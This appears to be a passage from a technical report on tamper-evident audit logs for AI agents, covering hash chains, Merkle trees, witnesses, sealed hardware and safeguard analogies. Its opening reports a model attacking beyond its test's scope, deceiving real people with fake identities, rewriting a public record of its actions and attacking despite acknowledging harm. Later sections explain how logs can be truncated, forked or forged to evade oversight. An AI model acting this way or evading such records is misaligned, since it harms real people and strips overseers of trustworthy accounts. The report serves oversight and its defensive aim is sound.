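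Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) agrees that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen such manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. Anthropic's finding of no concealment therefore holds for its own four incidents but not for this one.

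However, the deception was aimed at the software project. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's systems, and it did not report any tampering with its own logs. OpenAI's agents, which cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, came closer to that kind of tampering. The UK case adds an example of an agent rewriting a public record of its actions, without being told to, after someone questioned them.

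*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood its situation. The researchers restarted the task in a simulation, from the summary the model used to keep track of its work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Its faulty arguments about the maintainer all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

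The investigators call this evidence of "motivated reasoning" in favour of finishing the task, but they had no information about the model's training and their results cover only cybersecurity exercises. There is firmer support for the practical conclusion that asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for recording what it does. Six of the seven models the investigators compared frequently attacked in circumstances where the models said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

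In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Anthropic's newer models in 1 per cent or less. Models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

### Keeping the recorder apart from the system

The first defence against omission and alteration is a recorder that the monitored system cannot write to directly. Suppose every command from the hypothetical developer's agents passes through a gateway, a program that forwards commands to the machines that run them. The gateway uses its own account to copy each command to the log before forwarding it, and the agents' accounts have no access to the log storage. An agent can add a record by issuing a command, but it cannot choose what the record contains or remove it later.

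The developer also has to decide what the gateway should do with commands it cannot record. Blocking them means that a full disk stops the work, while forwarding them leaves a gap in the log when something has gone wrong. Blocking is the better rule for agents that can do serious damage, though engineers working to a deadline will object to the delays. The gateway records only what passes through it, but a second recorder at the edge of the network would catch connections that bypass it.

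AISI's experience shows the value of that second recorder. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The alert came from general network monitoring, not from anything designed to monitor the agents, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since added real-time monitoring of its tests and tighter controls on internet access. Speed matters because an attack is easier to prevent than to interrupt. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's reruns of the UK incident, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of cases once the attack was well under way.

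A recorder's administrators can usually delete its records. The developer should therefore give the logs and the monitored system different administrators, and neither group should have access to the other's machines. An engineer who wants to remove an awkward entry then needs help from a log administrator. The separation is weaker if one master account controls both sets of machines, or if copies of the same AI model do both jobs. Like other internal controls, it also does little to stop senior managers. A later section covers sealed equipment, which is meant to deal with an owner who controls everything.

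#### Sequence numbers

Sequence numbers reveal some deletions. The recorder gives each event the next whole number, so a log that jumps from 4,817,202 to 4,817,204 is missing a record. Tax authorities use the same idea when they require consecutively numbered invoices. Each recording machine needs its own series, since thousands of machines cannot easily share one counter. A crash may also cause a gap without any tampering, and someone then has to explain it.

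Three limits follow from how the numbers work:

- An event that never reaches the recorder never gets a number, so its absence leaves no gap.
- Deleting the most recent records leaves no gap either, unless the recorder regularly sends its latest number to someone outside.
- Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can renumber it, which is why designers add the hash chains described in the next section.

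### Checking the log against other records

Events that never reached the recorder may still leave evidence elsewhere. Reconciliation means comparing the log with records of the same activity made by other people or systems. Billing records show how much customers used a model. Network records show which machines communicated, when, and how much data they sent. Compute records show which processors were busy and for how long.

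An inspector who picks entries from the log and looks for them in the billing records can find invented events but not missing ones. To find missing events, the inspector has to start from the billing records and look for each item in the log. Financial auditors likewise start from delivery notes to check that a company has recorded all its sales.

The easiest way to check for missing records is to compare totals. Suppose the hypothetical developer has 10,000 AI processors, which can supply 240,000 processor-hours a day, and the cloud company hosting them reports 235,000 hours of use. If the log accounts for only 220,000, the developer must explain the other 15,000. This comparison could reveal an undeclared training run, but it would not reveal a break-in, because one agent working through the night uses too little computing power to change the total noticeably.

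Network records are better for that purpose. The machines in Anthropic's tests were supposed to have no connection to the internet, so any recorded outside connection would have been a warning. Anthropic instead had to search its transcripts afterwards, and its first search missed a set of them. It discovered the omission in August, while assembling material for METR, and found the fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts. A company that kept its logs for only the EU's six-month minimum might already have deleted the evidence.

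Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring, but the search could cover only transcripts that existed, and a Claude model judged the conduct of other Claude models. A network operator's list of connections would have been a more independent check. Such a list is useful only if someone understands what it shows, and OpenAI's engineers at first did not.

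### How many events to check

If the log and the outside source use matching identifiers, software can compare every event. Often the identifiers do not match, or the outside records are confidential and only a sample can be released. The inspector then needs to know how large a sample to take.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of events are missing from the log, and that the inspector draws 3,000 events at random from an independent source. Each draw has a 99.9 per cent chance of landing on an event that the log contains. The chance that all 3,000 do so is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore:

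1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95%

The size of the log hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it. What matters is the share of events missing, as these figures for the developer's 10 million events a day show:

| Share missing | Events missing per day | Chance that 3,000 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | Almost 100% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
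| 0.01% | 1,000 | 26% | About 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 3% | About 300,000 |

An inspector who finds no gaps in a sample would probably have noticed if one event in a thousand had been missing from the log, but the log could still be incomplete.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every real gap in the sample and raises no false alarms. In practice, clocks are out of sync and systems name the same event differently, so a properly recorded event can appear to have no match. If this happens to 1 per cent of properly recorded events, a sample of 3,000 will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the expected three real gaps, and someone has to investigate all of them.

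It also assumes that the developer cannot predict the sample or change the log after learning what the sample contains, so the inspector should obtain the log, or at least its hash, before drawing the sample.

#### Targeted omissions

People who hide something rarely remove events at random. If the developer omits only the 100 commands that one agent used to break into another company, the missing share is 0.001 per cent and 3,000 random checks will probably find nothing. The inspector can improve the odds by concentrating on the kinds of event that someone would have a reason to hide. If the outside source lists 20,000 connections a day from test machines to the internet, and the 100 missing events are among them, the missing share of that group is 0.5 per cent. About 600 checks within the group then give a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. Because the inspector has to guess the right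 group, some checks should remain purely random in case the missing events are elsewhere.

#### Sources that are not independent

The calculation fails if the outside source has the same gaps as the log. Some companies produce their bills from their event logs, so an event missing from the log is also missing from the bill, and an inspector who compares the two cannot detect the gap however many items they check. Sharing only some of the gaps still lowers the chance of detection. If nine-tenths of the events missing from the log are also missing from the comparison source, a gap of 0.1 per cent looks like 0.01 per cent, and the chance of detecting it with 3,000 checks falls from 95 to 26 per cent.

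A record is more trustworthy if another organisation creates it, and more so if that organisation loses money when the record is wrong. Bills are an example, because customers complain when they are charged too much and the seller loses income when it charges too little. This protection is weakest for the systems that most concern regulators. A developer does not bill customers for the agents it uses in its own research, and a developer that owns its data centres also keeps the compute records. The regulator may then have to rely on the developer's network provider or electricity supplier, neither of which can report what an agent did.

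## Cryptographic logs that reveal later changes

Comparing a log with billing or network records can expose missing events, but it may not reveal that someone later edited the remaining records. The nightly hash can reveal such edits, but it is slow to check and leaves each day's records unprotected until midnight. Cryptographers have been designing logs that reduce both weaknesses since the 1990s, and several researchers adapted those designs to AI agents in 2026.

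### Hash chains

A hash chain ties each record to the one before it. The recorder starts with a block of zeros, h₀, and computes a new hash for every record:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The latest hash therefore depends on every record so far. If a manager edits record 6,000,000 in a log of 10 million, that record's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Deleting, inserting or swapping records also breaks the chain. A regulator who received the latest hash at noon can check the morning's records against it without waiting for midnight.

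*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source library that builds such a chain for AI workflows. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second), and checking a chain of 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds. Nakrani altered 2,000 test logs by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting events, and the check detected every alteration.

That speed also helps a forger. An administrator who holds the whole chain can change a record and recompute every later hash, and the log will still pass the check. At the same rate, recomputing the hypothetical developer's 10 million hashes would take about two minutes. Nakrani acknowledges this weakness and suggests regularly depositing the latest hash with an independent service.

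### Keys that the recorder erases

Another defence is to make the forger's recomputation depend on a secret that no longer exists. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed this idea, known as forward security, in work that dates from 1998. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined it with a hash chain. Their design uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that only someone with the secret key can compute or check. Leaving out some labels, it works like this:

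1. The recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere, such as a regulator's server, share a starting key, A₀.
2. For record j, the recorder extends the hash chain to Yⱼ and computes the code Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ).
3. The recorder computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ).
4. It erases Aⱼ.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into the recorder just after record 5,000. It finds the key for record 5,001, but it cannot reverse the hash function to recover earlier keys, so it cannot compute a valid code for an altered earlier record. The trusted machine knows A₀, so it can compute every key. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each record, so the trusted machine can give a reviewer access to only some types of record.

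The scheme does not protect records written after the break-in, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. It also depends on the recorder erasing its keys. A company that runs the recorder could secretly keep A₀ from the first day and rebuild the log at any time. Forward security therefore defends against intruders and rogue agents, but it defends against the monitored company only if the keys are stored in hardware that the company cannot read.

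Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, identified two further weaknesses. An intruder can delete the newest records, which are most likely to describe the break-in, and the shortened chain still passes verification. The intruder can also rewrite somewhat older records and use the current key to put a valid code on the end of the chain. A reviewer will miss this change if the trusted machine checks only the last code, but the trusted machine will detect it if it receives the full log and checks every code. Ma and Tsudik propose combining all the codes into one and erasing the individual codes. An intruder then cannot delete the newest records without detection, because nobody can remove their contribution from the combined code.

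MACs also have a legal drawback, because anyone who can check one can also forge one. A company accused of misconduct could therefore claim that the regulator had invented the record. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this with public-key signatures, which let someone check a log without being able to forge it.

### Merkle trees

Proving that a single record belongs to a hash chain is slow because the developer has to supply every link between that record and a hash the regulator trusts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that such a proof could take 800 megabytes for a random record in a log of 80 million. Their design, based on a Merkle tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

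A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the pairs of hashes, and so on until one top hash remains. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that let a browser check it has reached the right website. The owner of a site can search the logs for certificates that it never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the hashes as follows:

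- Record: H(0x00 ‖ record)
- Pair: H(0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The different prefixes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. If the number of records is not a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below the total. With 10 million records, the left branch holds 8,388,608 and the right branch the other 1,611,392.

#### A tree of eight records

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. To combine two numbers, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results and keep the last two digits. Suppose the eight records have the hashes in the bottom row:

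```
                  75
             /          \
          99              54
        /    \          /    \
      65      72      19      71
     /  \    /  \    /  \    /  \
    12  47  35  81  33  60  94  27
    r1  r2  r3  r4  r5  r6  r7  r8
```

The hash above records 5 and 6 is 19, calculated from 3 × 33 + 7 × 60 = 519. The developer sends the top hash, 75, to the regulator.

Record 6 is the entry for an agent's deletion of a database. When a manager later changes "deleted" to "read", the record's hash changes from 60 to 63. The three hashes above it then change from 19 to 40, from 54 to 17, and from 75 to 16. The regulator holds a copy of the original top hash, 75, which no longer matches the altered log.

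The regulator does not need all eight records to discover this. An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree, and for record 6 it consists of three hashes: 33, 71 and 99. The regulator hashes the record it has received and combines the result with each of them in turn:

- 33 and 60 give 19
- 19 and 71 give 54
- 99 and 54 give 75

The altered record would give 40, then 17, then 16.

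A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the regulator had also received a top hash when the log had only six records. That hash was 30, from combining 99 and 19. The developer now supplies 19, 71 and 99. The regulator combines 99 and 19 to get the old top hash, 30, and then uses all three to get the new one, 75. If the manager had altered record 6 after the regulator received the old top hash, the developer would have to supply 40 in place of 19. Combining 99 and 40 gives 77, which doesn't match the old top hash of 30.

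The toy hash has only 100 possible values, so a forger could easily find a false record with the right hash. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which makes that search infeasible.

#### Proofs for ten million records

An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the top. The developer's daily log has 10 million records, which is between 2²³ and 2²⁴, so an inclusion proof needs at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes. For a year's log of 3.65 billion records, it needs at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels, so a proof for the daily log needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

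Small proofs make least privilege easier to apply. The regulator can keep the top hash, ask for the 50 records that matter to an inquiry and check each one, while the other 9,999,950 stay with the developer.

Those 50 proofs do not show that the developer has handed over every relevant record. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis on secure logging, lists the ability to check an excerpt for omissions as a desirable feature of a log. Crosby and Wallach offer a way to do this. The recorder marks certain events, such as internet connections, and every hash above them. When the regulator asks for all marked events, the developer must show that each branch it left out is unmarked. The method works only for categories the designers chose in advance, and only if the recorder marked the events correctly.

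### Witnesses for the top hash

A dishonest developer could keep two trees, showing the regulator one in which record 6 is harmless and an assessor another with the original record. Both readers would receive valid proofs and a valid signature, and they would notice the conflict only if they compared top hashes. Laurie and colleagues accept that their protocol does not solve this problem and say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach have readers exchange the top hashes they receive, which works if at least one honest reader sees the conflict.

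Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an outside organisation that countersigns the top hash, and the procedure has four steps:

1. The developer sends each witness the new top hash, the number of records and a consistency proof.
2. The witness checks that the new log extends the last one it signed.
3. If the check succeeds, the witness signs the new top hash and remembers it.
4. The regulator and assessors accept a top hash only if it carries enough countersignatures.

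The number of signatures to require depends on how many witnesses might cheat or fail. If there are n witnesses and each top hash needs k signatures, two conflicting top hashes need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, the developer would have to corrupt at least three to maintain two versions of the log. A threshold of three would let the log continue with two witnesses offline, but a single corrupt witness could let the developer get both versions signed.

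Witnesses never see the records, so they add little risk to confidentiality. If they countersigned every minute, each would receive little more than a megabyte a day, and anyone trying to alter records unnoticed would have less time to do so. At the developer's average rate, about 7,000 records arrive each minute, compared with 10 million between nightly hashes.

### What the designs miss

Hashing cannot correct an entry that was false when it was logged. If an agent disguises a command before it reaches the recorder, the hash tree preserves the disguised version. The table compares the designs and gives a remedy for each failure.

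| Failure | Hash chain | Forward-secure keys | Merkle tree with proofs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes an old record | Caught if a reader holds a later hash | Caught if the attacker arrived after the record | Caught if a reader holds a later top hash | Send hashes outside often |
| The entry was false from the start | Missed | Missed | Missed | A separate recorder and comparison with other sources |
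| Nobody logged the event | Missed | Missed | Missed | Comparison with other sources, or receipts |
| Someone cuts the end off the log | Caught only up to the last hash a reader holds | Missed, unless one combined code covers the log | Caught only up to the last top hash a reader holds | Top hashes on a fixed schedule, with a record count |
| Readers see different versions | Missed | Missed | Missed unless readers compare | Witnesses |

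The fixed schedule matters because an hour with no activity can otherwise look the same as an hour whose entries were deleted. If a top hash is due every minute, even when nothing has happened, a missing one is a warning that entries may have been deleted.

Receipts can help reveal events left out of a log when someone outside the company takes part in those events. In Certificate Transparency, a log returns a signed timestamp when it accepts a certificate. If the certificate never appears in the log, the timestamp is evidence against the log's operator. A developer could give customers similar receipts for their requests to a model. Regulators most need this protection for the developer's internal agents, but it is weakest there because no outside customer keeps a receipt.

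### Audit logs built for AI systems

The AI audit logs of 2026 mostly combine these older techniques. Their main contributions are definitions of what a record of an agent's action should contain and measurements of the overhead of protecting that record.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that records eight kinds of information about each action, including what the model proposed, which safety rules the proposal was checked against, whether a human approved it, what command ran and what changed as a result. The software links events in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees and posts the top hash of each tree to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain.

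The researchers edited and deleted events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone caught nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because no later event was linked to it. The hash chain and Merkle tree together caught every edit and deletion. Only the blockchain copy revealed a second version of the log, because each version was internally consistent.

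The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for ordinary logging, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the software had to sign a batch. For the hypothetical developer, the system would use nearly an hour of processor time each day, most of it for signing, and 5.1 gigabytes of storage. Most of these tests used artificial events on a single computer, so they are weak evidence of how the system would perform across thousands of machines.

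Agent Flight Recorder omits the model's reasoning text, partly because of privacy and the model providers' terms. Leaving it out loses little useful information when the text is as misleading as it was in the 2026 incidents, but reasoning text also helped investigators understand why Mythos 5 kept attacking. A regulator interested in deception would probably want the text stored separately, with its hash in the main log.

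#### Records lost before anyone protects them

A computer usually holds new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk. A crash before the write destroys the data, so an agent's action could take effect without leaving a record. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) addresses this with signed receipts for decisions made by a program that checks requests to an AI system. Each receipt shows whether the record has reached permanent storage, and the caller can refuse to proceed until it has.

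Forcing each record to disk, instead of leaving it in memory, cut the throughput of Beshane's prototype from about 27,193 requests a second to about 242 and raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The hypothetical developer averages 116 events a second, so a single recorder working at the slower rate could handle the average load but would fall behind whenever traffic more than doubled. A sensible compromise is to wait for permanent storage only before dangerous actions, such as deleting data or connecting to an outside system.

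Beshane reports its system's limits with unusual candour. An earlier paper on the same system reported performance that the released prototype did not reproduce, and Beshane removed the cryptographic component behind some of the earlier paper's claims. The new version still needs an outside witness to stop someone who controls the signing key from suppressing recent records or keeping two histories.

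Ordinary programming errors can also destroy evidence. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system that uses separate programs to plan, approve, execute and audit an agent's actions. The log was complete when the programs wrote to it one at a time, but 9.66 per cent of records were lost when two wrote simultaneously, and 31.32 per cent when eight did. These losses occurred without any attack, because the programs overwrote each other's entries and the software that read the log silently skipped damaged lines.

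Jing eliminated the record losses by making each program wait its turn and forcing every record to disk, although each write took about 4.5 times as long. Before the fix, a hash chain built from the surviving records would have passed every check despite the missing ones, so a regulator should ask for a test under heavy load before relying on a log's cryptographic checks.

| System | Protection | Measured cost | Important limit |
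|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | Hash chain | 22 microseconds per event | Whoever controls storage can rebuild the chain |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Hash chain, Merkle trees, public blockchain | 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Cannot detect actions that bypass the recorder |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | Signed receipts and Merkle trees | 242 requests a second with forced writes | Signer can keep two histories without a witness |
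| Separation-of-duties log (Jing) | Separate auditor, locked and forced writes | About 4.5 times the write delay | Damaged lines need a separate check |

Even a well-protected log can leak information through the size of its records. In a hospital, an unusually large encrypted record may indicate a medical scan. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) describes a log whose entries are all the same size, whatever the event. Kao works for a company that builds regulated AI systems, but the security proofs rest on standard assumptions about hashes and signatures.

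### Blockchains, witnesses and write-once storage

A top hash protects a log only if the developer cannot change every copy of the hash. A public blockchain can hold a copy that anyone can read and no single organisation controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting a hash for every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or $2.30 on a cheaper network that settles its transactions there. The cost depends on the number of postings, not the number of events. At those rates, the developer could post once a minute for about $9,900 a day on Ethereum or $3.30 on the cheaper network. The estimates are based on particular fees and currency prices, both of which fluctuate.

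The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. Two companies in different countries might face this problem after one company's agent damages the other's systems. A regulator and a developer can usually avoid it because the law can name acceptable witnesses in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

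For AI oversight, a few independent witnesses therefore seem the better default. A regulator, a university and an assessor in another country could each run one. Unlike a blockchain, they can refuse a top hash that does not extend the previous one and call the regulator when an expected hash fails to arrive. They could also collude, lose funding or give in to pressure from the same government, so their independence needs as much attention as their software. A regulator worried about these risks could have the witnesses post a daily hash to a blockchain as well, which would cost very little.

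Hashes and witnesses can reveal that a record is missing, but they cannot restore it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it requires write-once hardware or a paper printout. Write-once hardware, such as certain discs, accepts new data but does not let anyone overwrite old data.

Merkle trees suit write-once storage because a completed branch never changes, so the recorder can write it permanently. The protection depends on the equipment working correctly, as Crosby and Wallach note of commercial write-once appliances, and on who keeps the disc. A company with the only disc can destroy it or replace it with one containing a false history. Witnesses would expose the replacement, and a second disc kept outside the company would preserve the original history. Using both is affordable at 10 gigabytes a day.

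### Deleting personal data

A log that nobody can change conflicts with laws that give people a right to have their personal data erased. A user's message to a chatbot may contain a diagnosis or a home address, and deleting the message from a hash chain would break every later link.

The usual solution is to put only a hash of the request in the permanent log and keep the text elsewhere, where the company can delete it without breaking the chain. However, a plain hash may still reveal the data. For example, an ordinary graphics card can hash all 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers within seconds to find a match. The recorder should therefore add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

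Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event so that the company can erase it by destroying its key. The software derives the keys for a batch of events from one batch key, so destroying a single event's key does not erase the event while the batch key exists. The company has to save the other events' keys separately and then destroy the batch key too. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies European data protection law. Compliance may depend on whether the remaining details, such as times and account numbers, still identify a person.

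A company could also destroy keys to get rid of evidence. It could claim that an embarrassing transcript contained personal data and make it permanently unreadable. Each deletion should therefore create its own log entry with the legal reason and the name of the person who approved it, and the company should be unable to delete anything covered by a regulator's retention order.

Crosby and Wallach's method lets a logger delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that the deletions followed it. If the rule is to delete ordinary records after six months but keep safety alerts for five years, the logger can prove that the branches it removed contained no alerts, provided that the recorder marked the alerts correctly.

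### Signatures that must last for years

The EU's AI Office has five years to punish an infringement, so a record signed in December 2027 may be evidence in 2032. If someone learns to forge that type of signature in 2030, a valid signature dated 2027 will no longer prove much, because a forger could have made it later and backdated it.

Hashes are likely to stay secure for longer than signatures. A large enough quantum computer could forge the signatures that Beshane and Bindschaedler and colleagues use, but it would weaken SHA-256 much less. If a regulator has kept the top hash it received in 2027, it can still check the log in 2032, even if the signature can no longer be trusted. Crosby and Wallach mention publishing such hashes in a newspaper, which would be hard to alter because many libraries keep copies.

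Newer signature schemes aim to withstand quantum computers. Many rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where certain problems appear to be hard even for a quantum computer. Confidence in a new scheme can change quickly. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a US signature standard. According to The Hacker News (2026), the estimated work needed to break the middle-sized version fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations. That is still impractical, and nobody had deployed HAWK, but PostQuantum.com reported that its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

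In November, Anthropic published further results, including a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-DSA, the main US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, or ML-KEM, the related standard for exchanging encryption keys. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. On 3 December, the US standards agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it remained confident in its standards.

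These assessments support using ML-DSA today, but they are a weak basis for trusting one signature for a decade. A developer could sign each top hash twice, once with ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, a US standard that relies on hash functions instead of lattices. A forger would then have to break both. Even the smallest SLH-DSA signatures are nearly 8 kilobytes, so signing each of 10 million records a day would add at least 78 gigabytes of signatures daily, compared with about 11 megabytes for signing one top hash a minute.

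Archives also need to renew their signatures. Before a signing method fails, the archivist combines the top hash with its existing signatures, signs the result with a newer method and has witnesses countersign it. The new signature proves that the old ones existed while they were still hard to forge. Renewing them after the method has failed is too late, because the archivist can no longer tell a genuine old signature from a recent forgery.

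## Recording equipment that resists tampering by its host

Forward-secure keys protect a log from the company storing it only if the company cannot read the keys. The recorder therefore needs hardware that can hide the keys from its host, the monitored party on whose premises it sits. The host controls the building, the power and the repair staff, and can spend as long as it likes on an attack. The host also has reason to worry that a regulator's sealed box could copy model weights or customers' messages and send them out.

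Both sides will want to take the equipment apart before they trust it, but whoever was last alone with a device could have changed it. Arms control experts have suggested bringing more identical devices than the job needs and letting each side pick some at random to dismantle. If someone has modified 3 of 20 devices and the regulator dismantles 5, it has about a 60 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. The dismantled devices are never used, so they never hold any of the host's secrets.

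### The security module in German cash registers

A restaurant owner who can edit the till's records can delete some of the evening's sales and pay less tax. Since 2020, German law has required electronic cash registers to use a certified security device. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, describes its three parts as a security module, a storage medium and a digital interface. One such product, according to the data sheet for Eviden's *cryptovision TSE v2.1* (2024), is a microSD card with a security chip inside. A sale goes through these steps:

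1. The register opens a transaction as soon as the sale begins and passes the details to the device.
2. The security module adds the time and the next transaction number.
3. When the sale ends, the module adds the finishing time and signs the record with a secret key that the shopkeeper cannot read.
4. The device stores the signed record, and the register prints the transaction number on the customer's receipt.
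5. A tax inspector, who may arrive unannounced, exports the records and checks the signatures and the numbering.

The shopkeeper can destroy the card that signs the sales, but cannot change a past sale and sign the new version. A deleted sale leaves a gap in the sequence numbers. The records can stay in the shop until an inspection, so the tax office does not need a permanent connection that an intruder could use.

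The BSI's technical guideline for the scheme also fixes the data format and export interface, so an inspector can read records from any manufacturer's device in the same way. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act prescribes no common format for event logs, so each developer could hand over logs in a different format.

The main weakness is that the equipment can't record a sale nobody enters. If a waiter takes cash without using the register, the records show no transaction and no gap. Inspectors can buy a meal and later look for it in the records, and customers who keep their receipts have their own evidence.

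Certification has weaknesses too. After an accredited laboratory tested the Eviden card, the BSI (2024) certified until November 2032 that it meets the December 2018 version of the guideline. The requirements will be almost 14 years old when the certificate expires. The BSI (2021) also allows a device to keep its certification temporarily in justified exceptional cases. This is understandable, because suddenly withdrawing a certificate could put every shop with that device in breach of the law, but it means that a device with doubtful security may stay in use. An AI regulator could reduce the pressure to keep such a device certified by approving recorders from at least two manufacturers from the start.

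### Nuclear safeguards equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors cannot be everywhere, so cameras and radiation detectors watch long operations such as refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks. An older count by the IAEA gives more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. The equipment has to work without attention between visits, for example during an absence of three months, according to *Containment and Surveillance* (2021). The protection works in layers:

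1. Engineers design authentication into the equipment from the beginning. IAEA training slides warn that adding it later is expensive and may be impossible.
2. Sensors and data cables go inside tamper-indicating enclosures. These do not stop someone with a drill, but they show the damage. A small surface makes the inspector's examination quicker.
3. Each camera has its own long-lasting batteries, so cutting the power does not stop it, and it authenticates its data so that inspectors can recognise a false image.
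4. The equipment sends encrypted data to the IAEA, or inspectors review the recordings on site.
5. Inspectors examine the seals and enclosures, and compare the recordings with what the operator declared.

Remote transmission reduces the need for site visits. In a trial at the Mochovce power plant in Slovakia, described by Nuclear Engineering International, monitors took an image every five minutes and sent each day's images together by satellite. A person could look through the 288 images each camera produced per day, but an AI developer's event log is too large to review this way.

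#### Sharing the operator's instruments

Nuclear plant operators already have scales and detectors, and a second set for inspectors costs money and gets in the way. The Enhanced Data Authentication System, which its developers tested at the Springfields nuclear fuel site in England, copies the signal from an operator's instrument as close to the sensor as possible. It authenticates the copy for the inspectors and leaves the original signal undisturbed. A similar device could copy the commands passing through an AI developer's gateway. The inspectors still depend on everything before the point of copying, so if the operator sets a scale to read low, the system will authenticate the wrong weight.

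Whitlock (2024) argues that planning for safeguards when designing a plant avoids later refitting and makes remote transmission and shared equipment easier. The same is probably true of AI data centres. Reserving a locked rack and a cable route costs very little at the design stage and considerably more once the servers are running.

#### When the host stops cooperating

The best-known failure of this equipment involved open refusal by the host, with no broken seal or forged image. In February 2021, Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to recordings from some of the agency's cameras, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of them. The agency knew immediately but could not reconstruct what the cameras would have recorded. Tamper-evident equipment turns secret interference into open refusal, which helps only if refusal has consequences. An AI regulator that could suspend a model's use would be better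 placed to impose them than the IAEA was.

### Trusted execution environments

Sealing a camera is practical because few people need to open it. Sealing the hardware that runs a frontier model is less practical, because engineers constantly repair and replace its thousands of processors. A trusted execution environment is instead a protected area inside the processor, meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the area's memory and stops the operating system from reading it. The main designs for servers are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

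Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware of which software it is running. Suppose the regulator has approved a particular logging program for the hypothetical developer's servers:

1. Measurement. As the logger starts, the processor computes a hash of its code.
2. Signed report. The processor signs the hash with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine processor.
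3. Checking. The regulator's server compares the hash with that of the approved version.
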